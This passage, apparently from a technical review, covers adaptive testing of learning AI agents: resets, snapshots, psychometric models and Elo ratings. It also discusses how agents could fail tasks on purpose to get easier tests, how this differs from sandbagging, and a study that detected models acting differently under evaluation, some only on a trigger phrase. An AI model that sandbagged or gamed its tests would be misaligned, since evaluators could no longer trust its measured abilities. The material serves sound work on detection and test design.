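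These starting states are unusually misleading because Li and colleagues selected work that looked finished but wasn't. If the earlier agent had left a correct solution, a failed reset would make the task far too easy.

### Testing copies of a saved agent

Software has an advantage over people as a test-taker, because an evaluator can sometimes save its full state. From this *snapshot*, the evaluator can start many identical copies and give each one a different item. Nothing that one copy learns can reach the others, as long as they share no outside service or storage. If s is the saved state, the probability of a set of results is again a product:

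$$P(y_1, \dots, y_J \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_j \mid s)$$

This restores local independence between items, given the saved state. It also holds ability constant, because every copy starts with the same ability and answers only one item. The test can still be adaptive, since the computer can use one copy's result to choose the next copy's item.

In the earlier example, an agent's ability rose from 0 to 1.98 over 100 items, and a standard adaptive test gave an estimate of 0.99. If the evaluator took a snapshot just before the last item and tested copies of it, the estimate would be close to 1.98. A snapshot from before the first item would give an estimate close to 0.

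If the agent saved a misleading lesson early in the run, every copy of the snapshot also has it, even though other runs might have avoided it. Suppose that the final abilities from separate runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. Testing copies of one snapshot on 100 well-targeted Rasch items would measure that snapshot's ability with a standard error of 0.2. As an estimate of the average ability across runs, the same result would have a standard error of 0.36. Reducing that error below 0.3 would require testing snapshots from more runs, however many items were added.

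A snapshot has to include the environment if the agent has already changed it. For their command-line tasks, Li and colleagues reran the earlier agent's recorded commands on a fresh machine, then saved the machine's state, including any programs that were still running. They checked that each saved machine still worked and still failed the original tests. Each new attempt started from its own copy of the saved machine.

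Evaluators can't take a full snapshot of an agent if its model runs only on a company's servers. They can save the prompt and memory files, but not the model. If the company updates or withdraws the model, evaluators can't restore the earlier version.

### Wiping memory gives a score for a different system

When evaluators can't copy an agent, they may still be able to delete its memory before each item. This removes one source of carryover, but the score then applies to an agent with no memory, which is a different system from one with months of stored experience.

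Stored experience helped most of the agents that Xue and colleagues tested, but on some shuffled web tasks it hurt the agents that Ye and colleagues tested. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent will do at least as well in use as it did after its stored experience was wiped.

### Restoring a website

WebArena, the web benchmark in Ye and colleagues' experiments, is relatively easy to reset because evaluators run its websites themselves. According to *WebArena* (2023), each site comes as an image, a package containing all its code and data. To reset a site, the evaluator deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. One-minute resets for all 812 tasks would take 13.5 hours in total, but many tasks only require looking up information and don't need a reset.

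*WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stores only the parts of the disk that change in each such copy. This cut the start time for a copy of WebArena's shop from 9.0 seconds to 1.8 and its storage from 6.8 GiB to 28 MiB. The system can also copy a running site and return it to an earlier state. But each copy still needs about 1.7 GiB of working memory, so the test machine, which had 1,024 GiB, could hold fewer than 600 copies at once.

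Evaluators can treat a whole computer in the same way. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a set of macOS tasks, each task runs on a temporary layer over a shared original. The virtual computer is ready within 30 seconds, and the benchmark discards the layer when the task ends.

The timing of resets matters too. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes software that restores WebArena's sites before the next agent starts, so that the new agent doesn't find, for example, a user profile that the previous one edited. But a reset between agents doesn't undo the changes an agent makes during its own run, so one task could still affect the next.

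Live websites are much harder to restore because evaluators don't control them. For example, the WebVoyager benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 popular live sites, including Amazon and Google Maps, according to *WAREX* (2025). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) instead uses self-hosted copies of the sites that hold information for its tasks. This avoids problems with page layouts that change, account histories, blocks on automated visitors and unreliable resets. Each user's data is separate, so several agents can use the same copy of a site without affecting one another. But the agents can still search the open web, which the evaluators can't reset.

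Business software that runs on its maker's servers is an intermediate case. Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used a real test account on Salesforce's customer-management platform in *SCUBA*. A full reset would require a new account each time, which they considered impractical for large evaluations. Instead, they downloaded the account's configuration files at the start, compared them with the files after each task and reversed the changes. This "task-level" reset, as they describe it, relies on knowing which settings a task should change, so an agent's unexpected changes could remain.

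Restoring the settings also doesn't undo software updates. When Ye and colleagues used SCUBA the following year, they had to leave out 33 of its 300 tasks because website updates had made them invalid.

### Changes that arrive after the reset

A reset can also come too early. An agent may send a service a request to change a value just before its episode ends, and the service may make the change only after the evaluator has restored everything. Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated this with 200 pairs of runs, using fixed actions instead of a live AI model. The first run in each pair sent a request to change a value, and the second run succeeded only if its own value was still there at the end.

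When the runs shared the service's data, the first run spoiled the second in all 150 pairs where its change arrived late. In the other 50, the second run's set-up overwrote the change, so it did no harm. The problem disappeared when each run had separate data, and also when the evaluators waited for the first run's change to finish, then restored the value and checked it. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves, so these counts show how the problem arises but don't measure how common it is.

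Running the second task before the first also removed the effect. An evaluator who suspects carryover can therefore try the tasks in both orders, but one pair of runs would rarely be enough because an agent's results also vary by chance.

Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. The documentation clearly described how state was reset or deliberately kept for eight of them, but gave clear evidence that evaluators could count the runs separately for only three. For six, it didn't describe what happens to unfinished actions. One person did the review, and the benchmarks may have undocumented safeguards. The proposed remedy is to keep a record of every action or resource that could still matter after an episode, with evidence that it has finished or that the evaluator has removed it.

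### Robots and actions that nobody can undo

A robot usually needs a person to put objects back in place. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EARL, a benchmark for studying how robots learn when this rarely happens. It has six simulated tasks, such as closing a door or inserting a peg. Reinforcement learning experiments typically reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, but EARL does so only every 100,000 to 400,000. A robot learning to close a door therefore has to open it again before it can practise.

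EARL measures both the robot's average reward during training and how well it performs from a normal starting position afterwards. These measures can rank methods differently. In a task of moving a mug to a target, a method that seeks out unfamiliar situations scored 0.96 out of 1 after training, compared with 0.32 for a standard algorithm. But its average reward during training was 0.001, compared with 0.012 for the standard algorithm, because the standard algorithm tends to stay at the target and keep collecting rewards.

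Learning without resets was often much harder. With frequent resets, the standard algorithm learned to insert the peg perfectly, while the best method with rare resets scored 0.02. But when the mug task started from random positions instead of the usual ones, the score of the algorithm trained with frequent resets fell by 37%, compared with 2% and 14% for two methods trained with rare resets. A test that always starts from the same clean state can miss this weakness.

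EARL still relies on resets for its measurements. Every 10,000 steps, it tests the robot in ten episodes from a fresh start and keeps the results out of the training data. This is easy in a simulation, but with a physical robot, a person would have to reset the scene for each episode.

*Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) introduced a method that did better overall on EARL than any earlier method without frequent resets. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that EARL still includes occasional resets, so it doesn't show how robots would learn with none. EARL also doesn't test whether robots can keep adapting when their goals change without warning. Jelly Bean World, a simulation in which an agent keeps exploring a computer-generated world, is closer to learning without end.

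An agent cannot reverse some actions from within the environment. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. A person can put the object back, but nobody can restore a broken glass or make someone forget an email they have read. The evaluator then has to use a replacement or a simulation, or accept that later episodes start from a different state.

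### Choosing trials when resets take time

If resets are slow, the most informative item may not be the best choice. Suppose one Rasch item matches the agent's ability and provides information of 0.25, but takes ten minutes including the reset. Another is about 1.5 logits off target and provides only 0.15, but takes three minutes. If there are enough items of each kind, an hour of testing gives:

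| Information per item | Minutes per item | Information per minute | Items in an hour | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.025 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 0.050 | 20 | 3.0 | 0.58 |

The quicker items provide twice as much information in the same time. A standard adaptive test would choose the slower ones, because it doesn't account for how long each item takes.

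Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, applied this idea to robots. Their method trains a neural network on the results so far to predict how each robot control program will do on each task. It then picks the combination with the highest value of

$$\frac{I}{\lambda c + 1}$$

where I is the expected information, c is the cost of switching from the current task and λ sets how much that cost matters. The 1 in the denominator keeps the value finite when the robot stays on the same task. It also works like a fixed cost for each trial, which can change the choice. If the ten and three minutes in the example were only for switching, and every trial took another ten minutes, the totals would be 20 and 13 minutes. The more informative item would then be slightly better, at 0.0125 per minute compared with 0.0115.

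Anwar and colleagues tested the method on existing results from real and simulated robots, including one set with 81 tasks and five control programs. Choosing trials by expected information often let them estimate average performance with less effort than choosing at random. It was only slightly better for predicting the full range of results, such as how often a robot does very badly.

The method looks only one choice ahead, so it can miss the benefit of a switch that takes a lot of effort but makes many later trials easier to run. It also assumes that every trial takes the same effort, but a failed attempt to pour milk may leave a mess to clean up.

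The control programs in this study didn't learn between trials. If a robot does learn, choosing trials to reduce reset effort could increase carryover, because the next trial that needs the least resetting is often the same task or a very similar one, where recent experience is likely to help most.

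## Can a test-taker exploit the way the test adapts?

An adaptive test gives easier items after failures, so a test-taker can get an easier test by failing on purpose. Whether this improves the score depends mainly on how evaluators calculate it and whether the test-taker can go back and change answers.

### Failing first and correcting later

If a candidate deliberately answers every question incorrectly, the computer keeps lowering its estimate of their ability and choosing easier questions. If the test allows candidates to revise their answers at the end, this candidate can then correct their answers to a whole set of very easy questions.

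Ability estimates take difficulty into account, so correct answers to easy questions shouldn't produce a high score. But a perfect record can, because it has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate and the test has to assign an arbitrary maximum, such as 3.5. A candidate of ability 1 who ends up with 30 Rasch items of difficulty −3 has a 58% chance of getting them all right and scoring 3.5. One mistake lowers the estimate to 0.37, and two lower it to −0.36. With Bayesian scoring and a standard normal prior, even a perfect record would score only 0.71, which is below the candidate's true ability.

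A subtler strategy is to use the next question as a clue. If it seems easier than the last one, the last answer was probably wrong, so the candidate goes back and changes it.

Because of these strategies, most adaptive tests didn't allow candidates to review their answers, according to Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*. But candidates dislike this rule, and it can make scores less accurate by raising anxiety and preventing people from correcting slips. Cui and colleagues, who worked for the American testing organisation ACT, therefore simulated several compromises. Their 10,000 simulated candidates each answered 30 questions from a bank of more than 1,000, and a perfect record scored 3.5. Some candidates first answered incorrectly on purpose and others first answered at random, then both groups corrected what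 they could:

| Review rule | Typical error, wrong on purpose | Average score gain, wrong on purpose | Typical error, random first | Average score gain, random first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| At most five changes | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Review within two blocks of 15 | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Review within three blocks of 10 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.27 | −0.01 |
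| Review within six blocks of 5 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Allowing review within blocks of five questions did almost no harm compared with the typical error of 0.22 for honest candidates who couldn't review. Without limits on review, strong candidates tended to gain from answering incorrectly on purpose, while weak ones tended to lose. Using the next question as a clue raised scores by 0.05 on average under every rule. Cui and colleagues assumed that this clue let candidates rule out only one of five options.

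The GMAT is an adaptive test for business school applicants. According to GMAC (2024), which runs the test, the previous edition allowed no changes to answers, while the current one allows unlimited review but at most three changed answers per section.

### When a failure stays on the record

An agent usually can't reopen an episode after the evaluator has scored it. In a test of 16 well-targeted Rasch items with a standard normal prior, one deliberate failure lowers the final estimate by about 0.1 logits on average. The easier items that follow don't make up for it, because the scoring accounts for their difficulty.

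Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, study when a test-taker who wants to pass should try hard on every task. In their model, the examiner wants to pass able test-takers and fail the others, and failing a task on purpose takes no effort. They prove that full effort is the best strategy in an optimal test if no one who should fail is better at any task than anyone who should pass, and if one kind of task is more informative than all the others. The examiner can then use only that kind of task and pass everyone who succeeds often enough.

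Rasch items of different difficulty don't meet the second condition. Success on the harder item is stronger evidence of high ability, but failure on the easier item is stronger evidence of low ability, so neither item is more informative overall. The proof therefore doesn't rule out deliberate failure in an ordinary adaptive test.

The first condition can fail when test-takers have uneven skills. Deb and Stewart give the example of a job candidate who pretends not to know something because the follow-up questions would be more damaging. An agent that is good at repairing programs but bad at using websites could have a similar reason to fail a task deliberately. Ability is also constant in the model, so it doesn't cover an agent that fails on purpose so that it will be given tasks it can learn from.

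### The anytime test's defence

Deliberate failure is a bigger problem in the anytime test, because its score is the mean reward, with no adjustment for difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an agent that earns almost 1 in a simple environment, moves up to a more complex one, and earns −0.01 there. If any negative reward were enough to send it back down, the agent could repeat the cycle and average almost 0.5 without ever leaving the simplest levels.

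Their defence is to make the drop in complexity proportional to the penalty. A reward of 0.98 multiplies the complexity level by 1 + 0.98/2, or 1.49. To return to the original level in one step, the agent needs a reward r for which

$$1 + \frac{r}{2} = \frac{1}{1.49}$$

This gives r = −0.66. The two rewards then average 0.16 instead of almost 0.5.

But an agent can do better by occasionally failing completely. A reward of −1 halves the complexity level, while a perfect reward raises it by only half. Seven rewards of 0.98 and four of −1 therefore leave the level almost unchanged, and their average is 0.26.

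Failing on purpose in some environments could raise an agent's score in a long test, where the score of an agent that always tries its best can fall towards zero. The strong agent in the earlier example, which earned 0.5 only up to complexity 20, scored 0.035 after 200 environments. If it mixed rewards of 0.5 with complete failures to keep its level steady, it could average about 0.13.

An agent can't collect high scores in trivial environments indefinitely, because the test bans repeated environments and the few simple ones soon run out. But the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, reaching about a million at 20 bits. An agent that can handle environments of that length could stay at that level for a very long time without repeating one.

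### How an agent could learn the rule

An agent can discover this strategy from experience if it remembers its earlier results, but not if it starts every episode afresh, because failing hurts it in one episode and helps it in the next. In the example of a standard adaptive test, an agent of ability 0 has a 60% chance of success on its second item if it failed the first, and 40% if it succeeded. If the gap stayed that large, the agent would need about 100 episodes before the difference was twice its standard error. A language model may not need this experience, since its training data could include descriptions of adaptive testing.

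The agent also needs a reason to use what it has learned. Failing on purpose brings no benefit if training rewards only the current episode. But if training rewards total performance over a whole run, ordinary reinforcement learning could lead the agent to fail whenever that makes later tasks easier.

Such an agent is adapting to its rewards and needn't have any notion of a test or an evaluator. This differs from *sandbagging*, which normally means underperforming on purpose to give evaluators a false impression. The two can produce the same results, but evaluators could try to tell them apart by choosing later tasks without regard to earlier results. An agent that fails only to get easier tasks should then eventually stop failing, though it may take many episodes to notice the change, whereas one that is trying to look weak would have no reason to stop.

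### Answers that don't fit any one ability

Evaluators can also look for unusual patterns in the answers. A *person-fit statistic* measures how improbable a test-taker's answers are at their estimated ability. Suppose two agents each try four Rasch items, with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One succeeds only on the two easy items and the other only on the two hard ones. Both have an estimated ability of 0, but at that ability the first pattern has a probability of 0.41 and the second 0.001. No other ability would make the second pattern more likely.

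A widely used person-fit statistic is $l_z$, which compares the logarithm of the likelihood, ℓ, with the value the model expects:

$$l_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}$$

The mean and variance are computed for a test-taker whose true ability equals the estimate. Large negative values of $l_z$ are suspicious. The first agent's $l_z$ is 0.9 and the second's is −4.5.

If the true ability were known, $l_z$ would approximately follow a standard normal distribution in a long test. But evaluators have to estimate ability from the same answers, which makes the statistic vary less. Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that uncorrected normal thresholds therefore flag too few people.

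### What person-fit found in safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tried $l_z$ in August 2026 on language models that were told they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The test used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that counts refusals as successes. The researchers call this added caution sandbagging, although here it raised the models' scores.

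To set the threshold, they took the lowest 10% of $l_z$ values among 171 models without these instructions, so the false-alarm rate was 10%. The table gives the share of manipulated runs that the statistic flagged:

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% (28 of 31) |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% (29 of 30) |
| On every request | 35% (11 of 31) |

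The $l_z$ statistic worked well when models changed their behaviour on only some requests. A model that is more cautious on every request mostly looks like an ordinary model with a higher score, so $l_z$ has less to detect. To catch these cases, the researchers compared each model's result on 40 items with its earlier ability estimate. The comparison flagged 84% of the models that were cautious throughout, whose estimated ability had risen by a median of 1.69 logits.

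A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if manipulation is rare. If 5% of tested models were extra cautious in only one category, just under a third of flagged models would be real cases. The researchers also warn that models following an instruction may be easier to catch than models trained to behave differently in tests.

These results come from a fixed test. Dünya (2024), in *Adapting the Person Fit Analysis*, notes that standard person-fit statistics are worse at detecting problems in adaptive tests, because the tests are shorter and each person's items are similar in difficulty. If every Rasch item exactly matched the person's estimated ability, every pattern of answers would be equally likely, so none could look suspicious.

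### Why learning sets off the same alarm

Dünya lists warming up as a cause of unusual answer patterns, alongside cheating, guessing and fatigue. Learning can also cause them. Suppose the four items in the example were given from easiest to hardest, and an agent's ability rose from −3 during the first two to 3 during the last two. The probability of the suspicious pattern, in which the agent fails the easy items and passes the hard ones, would then be 0.41 instead of 0.001.

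If the same agent got the hard items first, it would probably fail those and then succeed on the easy ones. This pattern would give a normal $l_z$ value, because $l_z$ doesn't depend on the order of the answers. The statistic can therefore flag an honest learner in one test and fail to detect learning in another.

Comparing an agent's current ability estimate with an earlier one is even less suitable when the agent learns, because any substantial learning will look like manipulation. The agent that gained 1.98 logits over 100 items changed more than the typical model told to be cautious on every request.

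Some methods use the order of the answers. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000), in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, keep running totals of the differences between actual and expected results, which reveal long runs of unexpected successes or failures. For the agent that learned over 100 items, the fixed-ability model predicts about 31 successes in the first half and 19 in the second, but the agent should get about 25 in each. An unchanging agent's count would typically differ from the prediction by only two or three by chance. Sinharay (2016), in *Person Fit Analysis in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proposed three statistics for detecting an abrupt change during the test.

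These methods can show that the results changed partway through, but not why. An agent that failed on purpose at first could produce the same record as one that learned. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine what the agent did in the episodes, but it isn't enough on its own to conclude that the agent cheated.

### Making the next item less predictable

Evaluators can also make item selection partly random, as adaptive tests for people already do to limit how often each item appears. Cui and colleagues' simulated test picked each item at random from the 25 most informative. ATLAS, the adaptive method for language models, picks at random from the top five. Li and colleagues report that this kept the average item to under 12% of tests, and that tests shared 13% to 24% of their items.

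One adaptive design proposed for the PISA school assessment is more random early in the test. According to *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, it picks the item with the highest value of

$$w = (1 - s)R + sI$$

where I is the item's information, R is a random number between zero and the highest information available, and s is the share of the test already completed. The first choice is completely random, and information counts for more as the test goes on. This should cost relatively little precision, because the early ability estimates are too poor to target items well anyway.

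Using items more evenly can also make a test longer. *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations* (2025) simulated five selection methods that aimed for a standard error of 0.2. Their typical errors differed by at most 0.007. Always choosing the most informative item gave the shortest tests but left 35.6% of the bank unused, compared with 5.0% for the method that spread use most evenly.

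Picking at random from the most informative items gives little protection against deliberate failure. Failing still lowers the agent's ability estimate, so the test will tend to select easier items. To weaken that link, evaluators have to choose some items without using the agent's results.

Suppose the test designers pick a fifth of the items at random from a bank whose difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Compared with perfect targeting, the standard error rises by about 2% for an agent of ability 0 and 6% for one of ability 2. But failing still makes the other four fifths of the items easier. Choosing every item at random would remove the incentive to fail completely, but it would raise the standard error by 47% for the agent of ability 2.

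Scoring that accounts for difficulty is a better first defence than random items, since it removes most of the benefit of easy items without making the test less precise. A modest share of random items is still useful as a check, because person-fit statistics need a mix of easy and hard items.

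## Can a statistical model of changing ability repair the adaptive test?

A model that lets ability change can remove much of the bias that a learning agent causes in an adaptive test, if the model describes the agent's learning roughly correctly. But the ability estimate becomes less precise.

Take the agent whose ability rose by 0.02 logits per item, from 0 to 1.98 over 100 items. The fixed-ability model put it at 0.99, with a standard error of 0.21. Suppose the evaluator fits a straight line instead, with one parameter for the starting ability $\theta_1$ and one for the learning per item, r. The log-odds of success on the item in position k are then

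$$\theta_1 + r(k-1) - b_k$$

If the listed difficulties are right and the items are well targeted, this model estimates the starting and final ability correctly on average. But the standard error at either end is about 0.40, as large as a 25-item test would give for a fixed ability, because the same 100 answers are used to estimate a slope as well as a level. The estimate of r has a standard error of 0.007, which is small enough to show that the agent is learning. In a 30-item test it would be 0.042, twice the learning rate, so the evaluator couldn't tell this agent from one that never changes.

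Few agents improve at a constant rate, so other models make learning depend on the agent's answers, let ability drift up or down, or keep a rating that the computer updates after every answer.

### When one answer changes the next

Verhelst and Glas (1991), in *A Dynamic Generalization Of The Rasch Model*, extended the Rasch model to test-takers who learn from their own successes. The log-odds of success on item k become

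$$\theta - b_k + g_k(s)$$

where s is the number of earlier successes and $g_k(s)$ is what they add, with $g_k(0) = 0$. Here θ is the ability at the start of the test.

Since only the gap between ability and difficulty matters in a Rasch model, the analyst can treat the person as unchanging and suppose instead that the item comes in several versions of different difficulty. The third item of a test becomes three *virtual items*, one each for people with zero, one and two earlier successes. Each person answers one of them, and the other two count as missing data. (The term comes from the 1993 journal version, *A dynamic generalization of the Rasch model*.)

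This device turns a model of learning into an ordinary Rasch model with gaps in the data. The gaps are harmless because which virtual item a person gets depends only on recorded answers, and adaptive item selection is harmless for the same reason. The model should therefore also work in an adaptive test, where both the real item and its virtual version depend on recorded answers.

Conditional maximum likelihood, a popular way of estimating Rasch difficulties, does fail with virtual items. It compares people who have the same number of successes on the same items, which removes ability from the calculation. But the list of virtual items a person answered and their total number of successes always determine every answer, so the conditional probability is 1 whatever the difficulties are. For example, someone who answered the second and third items in their "one earlier success" versions and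 had two successes in total must have succeeded, failed and succeeded again.

Verhelst and Glas show that marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, still works. The assumed distribution matters here because the model must estimate how much of the link between earlier and later successes comes from differences in ability and how much from learning.

The general version also needs a lot of data. A test of k items has k(k + 1)/2 virtual items, so a 20-item test has 210 and a 100-item test has 5,050. Each virtual item needs at least one success and one failure. If the chance of success on every item were one half, only one test-taker in 524,288 would reach the twentieth item with 19 successes.

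Analysts therefore add restrictions. If every success adds the same amount to ability, the model needs only one more parameter than the Rasch model. A slightly richer version uses one amount for successes and another for failures. Analysts can compare the versions with a likelihood-ratio test to see whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. If test-takers learn equally from successes and failures, analysts can separate learning from item difficulty only if the order of the items varies. Giving two different orders to equivalent groups is enough. In 2000, Verguts and De Boeck applied a dynamic Rasch model to people who may learn while they solve an intelligence test.

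These versions assume that nobody forgets, so a success 90 items ago counts as much as the latest one. Verhelst and Glas call this assumption somewhat unrealistic. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which just the previous answer matters. That version has only 199 virtual items for a test of 100 items. They present it mainly as a way to test local independence, because it becomes the ordinary Rasch model when the previous answer has no effect.

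The simple versions also ignore which items taught the agent something. Learning factors analysis, one of several methods that Sigfrid and colleagues review, allows for this by counting practice separately for each skill. The log-odds of success are

$$\alpha + \sum_c (\gamma_c m_c - \beta_c)$$

where α is the starting ability, and the sum covers the skills that the item requires. For skill c, $m_c$ is the number of earlier items that involved it, $\gamma_c$ is what each of them added and $\beta_c$ is the difficulty. Evaluators with 100 repair tasks from five code repositories could treat each repository as a skill. They would then have five learning rates to estimate instead of the 9,900 effects of one task on another. However, the tenth task in a repository adds as much as the first in this model, while an agent that has written down how to run the tests may have little more to learn.

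Verhelst and Glas point out that learning rates that differ between individuals are easy to add to the formula but hard to estimate. An average learning rate is often useful in education, but someone evaluating an agent usually wants to know how fast that particular agent learns.

### Ability that moves between tests

*Dynamic item response models* describe how ability changes over time without saying which answer caused the change. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing*, by Wang, Berger and Burdick, applies one to schoolchildren who took reading tests on a computer. Their growth equation is

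$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + c\,(1 - \rho\,\theta_{t-1})\,\Delta_t + w_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is a pupil's ability on test day t, c is the pupil's own growth rate and $\Delta_t$ is the number of days since the last test. The model counts at most 14 days of growth between tests, since pupils may not improve during a holiday. The factor in brackets slows growth as ability rises. With ρ = 0.118, an estimate from the testing company MetaMetrics, growth would stop at about 8.5 logits. The last term, $w_t$, is a random change in either direction, and its variance grows in proportion to the time since the last test.

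The observation equation connects ability to the answers. The log-odds of success on an item are

$$\theta_t - a + d_t + u + e$$

where a is the text's listed difficulty. The *day effect* $d_t$ shifts all of a pupil's answers on one day, for example because of illness. The *test effect* u shifts all the answers about one text, perhaps because the pupil already knows the subject. The last term, e, is the difference between the individual item's difficulty and the text's.

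The model needs e because nobody could calibrate the items. The computer removed words from a text at random and asked the pupil to fill each gap from four options, so hardly any two pupils saw the same item. Wang and colleagues took the average difficulty from a formula for text complexity and assumed individual items vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.73 logits. Evaluators who generate new environments for every agent have the same problem and could handle it the same way.

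The database covers 1,983 pupils in Mississippi over two years, but the published results are for a sample of 25. The day effects and test effects were clearly greater than zero for almost all of these pupils, so local independence failed even after the model allowed for growth. The random part of the change had a standard deviation of 0.061 logits after one day, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.076. Because the variance grows with time, the standard deviation reaches about 0.6 logits after 100 days.

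Some pupils' ability estimates dropped after a long break. They may have read less in the holidays or got out of practice with the software. The data can't separate these explanations.

Wang and colleagues made two kinds of estimate. A retrospective estimate uses all of a pupil's answers, including later ones, while an on-line estimate uses only the answers so far, as an adaptive test must. Wang and colleagues treated the retrospective estimates as the truth and found that the on-line ones had a typical error of 0.29 logits, compared with 0.36 for the company's existing method. This comparison is biased towards the new model, because that model also produced the retrospective estimates.

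Ability was easier to estimate in this study than it would be for an agent, for three reasons. First, the model assumes that ability stays constant within a day, so many answers can count towards one value of $\theta_t$. In a simulation with 40 items per day, the 95% intervals contained the true ability 98% of the time. An agent that learns after every task gives only one answer at each level of ability. Second, the size of the random changes couldn't be estimated well on-line, so Wang and colleagues took it from the retrospective analysis. An evaluator would likewise need earlier runs of a similar agent. Third, the tests came at irregular intervals, whereas an agent's tasks usually come at regular steps. With equal intervals, a good day could easily be mistaken for a temporary gain in ability.

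### Why precision stops improving

When ability drifts at random, old answers become less informative about current ability, so a longer test eventually stops making the estimate more precise. This limit follows from how these models update their uncertainty.

Let v be the variance of the estimate after an item, which is the square of the standard error. Before the next item, ability drifts by a random amount with variance q, so the uncertainty grows to v + q. The next item then adds information I. Since information is one over the variance, the new variance v′ satisfies

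$$\frac{1}{v'} = \frac{1}{v + q} + I$$

At first, each item adds more information than the drift destroys. As the estimate improves, the same drift does more damage to it, until gain and loss are equal. Setting v′ = v gives

$$v^2 + qv - \frac{q}{I} = 0, \qquad v = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q/I}}{2}$$

Suppose the drift has a standard deviation of 0.1 logits per item, so q = 0.01, and each item is a perfectly targeted Rasch item with I = 0.25. Then v = 0.195 and the standard error settles at 0.44. For a fixed ability, about 20 items would give the same precision, and 100 items would give 0.20. Other amounts of drift give other limits:

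| Drift per item (standard deviation, logits) | Lowest standard error | Items that would give the same precision for a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.62 | 10 |

A drift of 0.1 logits per item is fast by human standards. The pupils in the reading study would take almost three days to drift 0.1 logits.

Because of this limit, a test set to stop at a standard error of 0.30 will never stop if the drift is more than about 0.045 logits per item.

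More informative items lower the limit. With a discrimination of 2 and perfect targeting, each item has an information of 1, and the standard error for a drift of 0.1 falls to 0.31. The evaluator can also wait until the run is over and use later answers as well as earlier ones. For an ability in the middle of a long run of Rasch items, this reduces the standard error from 0.44 to 0.32. It doesn't help with the agent's final ability, because there are no later answers. Testing copies of a snapshot avoids the limit, because the saved ability doesn't drift.

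### Running ratings

A simpler approach comes from chess. The Elo system, named after Árpád Élő, gives each player a rating and adjusts it after a game. In testing, the item takes the place of the opponent. After each answer, the new rating is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + K\,(y - P)$$

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, P is the chance of success that the Rasch model predicts from the current rating, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 0.4, a success on an item with an even chance raises the rating by 0.2.

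The formula requires no model of growth and almost no computation. It is also close to the best possible method when ability drifts randomly and its standard error has settled, because the Bayesian update then takes nearly the same form, with K equal to the squared standard error. For a drift of 0.1 logits per item, K is about 0.2.

If the agent improves steadily, the rating lags behind. A small K makes the lag worse, while a large K makes the rating jump around with every lucky or unlucky answer. For an agent that learns 0.02 logits per item and gets items at its current rating, the errors eventually settle at about these values, in logits:

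| K | Lag behind true ability | Random error | Combined typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a K of 0.2 or 0.4, the rating is much closer to the agent's final ability than the fixed-ability estimate, which was about 1 logit too low after 100 items. The rating is less accurate than the straight-line model, whose error was 0.40, but it can be used without assuming that the agent's ability rises in a straight line.

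Sigfrid and colleagues found the same trade-off in the records of 919 young chess players. They used one game from each month in which a player was active and compared the resulting ratings with official ratings based on many more games. The best K was 0.8. When they used one game from every other active month, so that players changed more between games, the best K rose to 1.3 and the typical error after ten games rose from 0.84 to 1.08 logits.

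One proposed method uses the Elo rating only to rank a player among others who have played the same number of games. A separate curve gives that group's average ability and spread at each stage. With the widely spaced games, this method reduced the error after ten games from 1.08 to 0.80. Fitting the curve requires data from about 50 earlier learners. Evaluators rarely have 50 comparable agents, but they could run one agent 50 times if they can restore its starting state.

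Elo ratings also lack standard errors, which is a weakness in formal testing. *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* traces this to the unknown distribution of the ratings' errors, which is unknown even when ability is constant. Without standard errors, an adaptive test can't stop at a chosen precision, and an evaluator can't test whether a rise in the rating is more than chance.

### When the item ratings move too

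Many learning platforms also use the Elo formula to estimate item difficulty. Each success raises the pupil's rating and lowers the item's, so the platform can start without calibrating items first. This method would appeal to AI evaluators, who have few earlier results, but it causes two problems when test-takers learn.

The first is that item difficulties drift. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch platform that collects about a million answers a day. As pupils improved, they kept doing better than expected, and each unexpected success lowered an item's rating. In one game, the average item rating fell from 5 to −4 in two years. One pupil's rating fell along with the items', so the pupil appeared to be getting worse.

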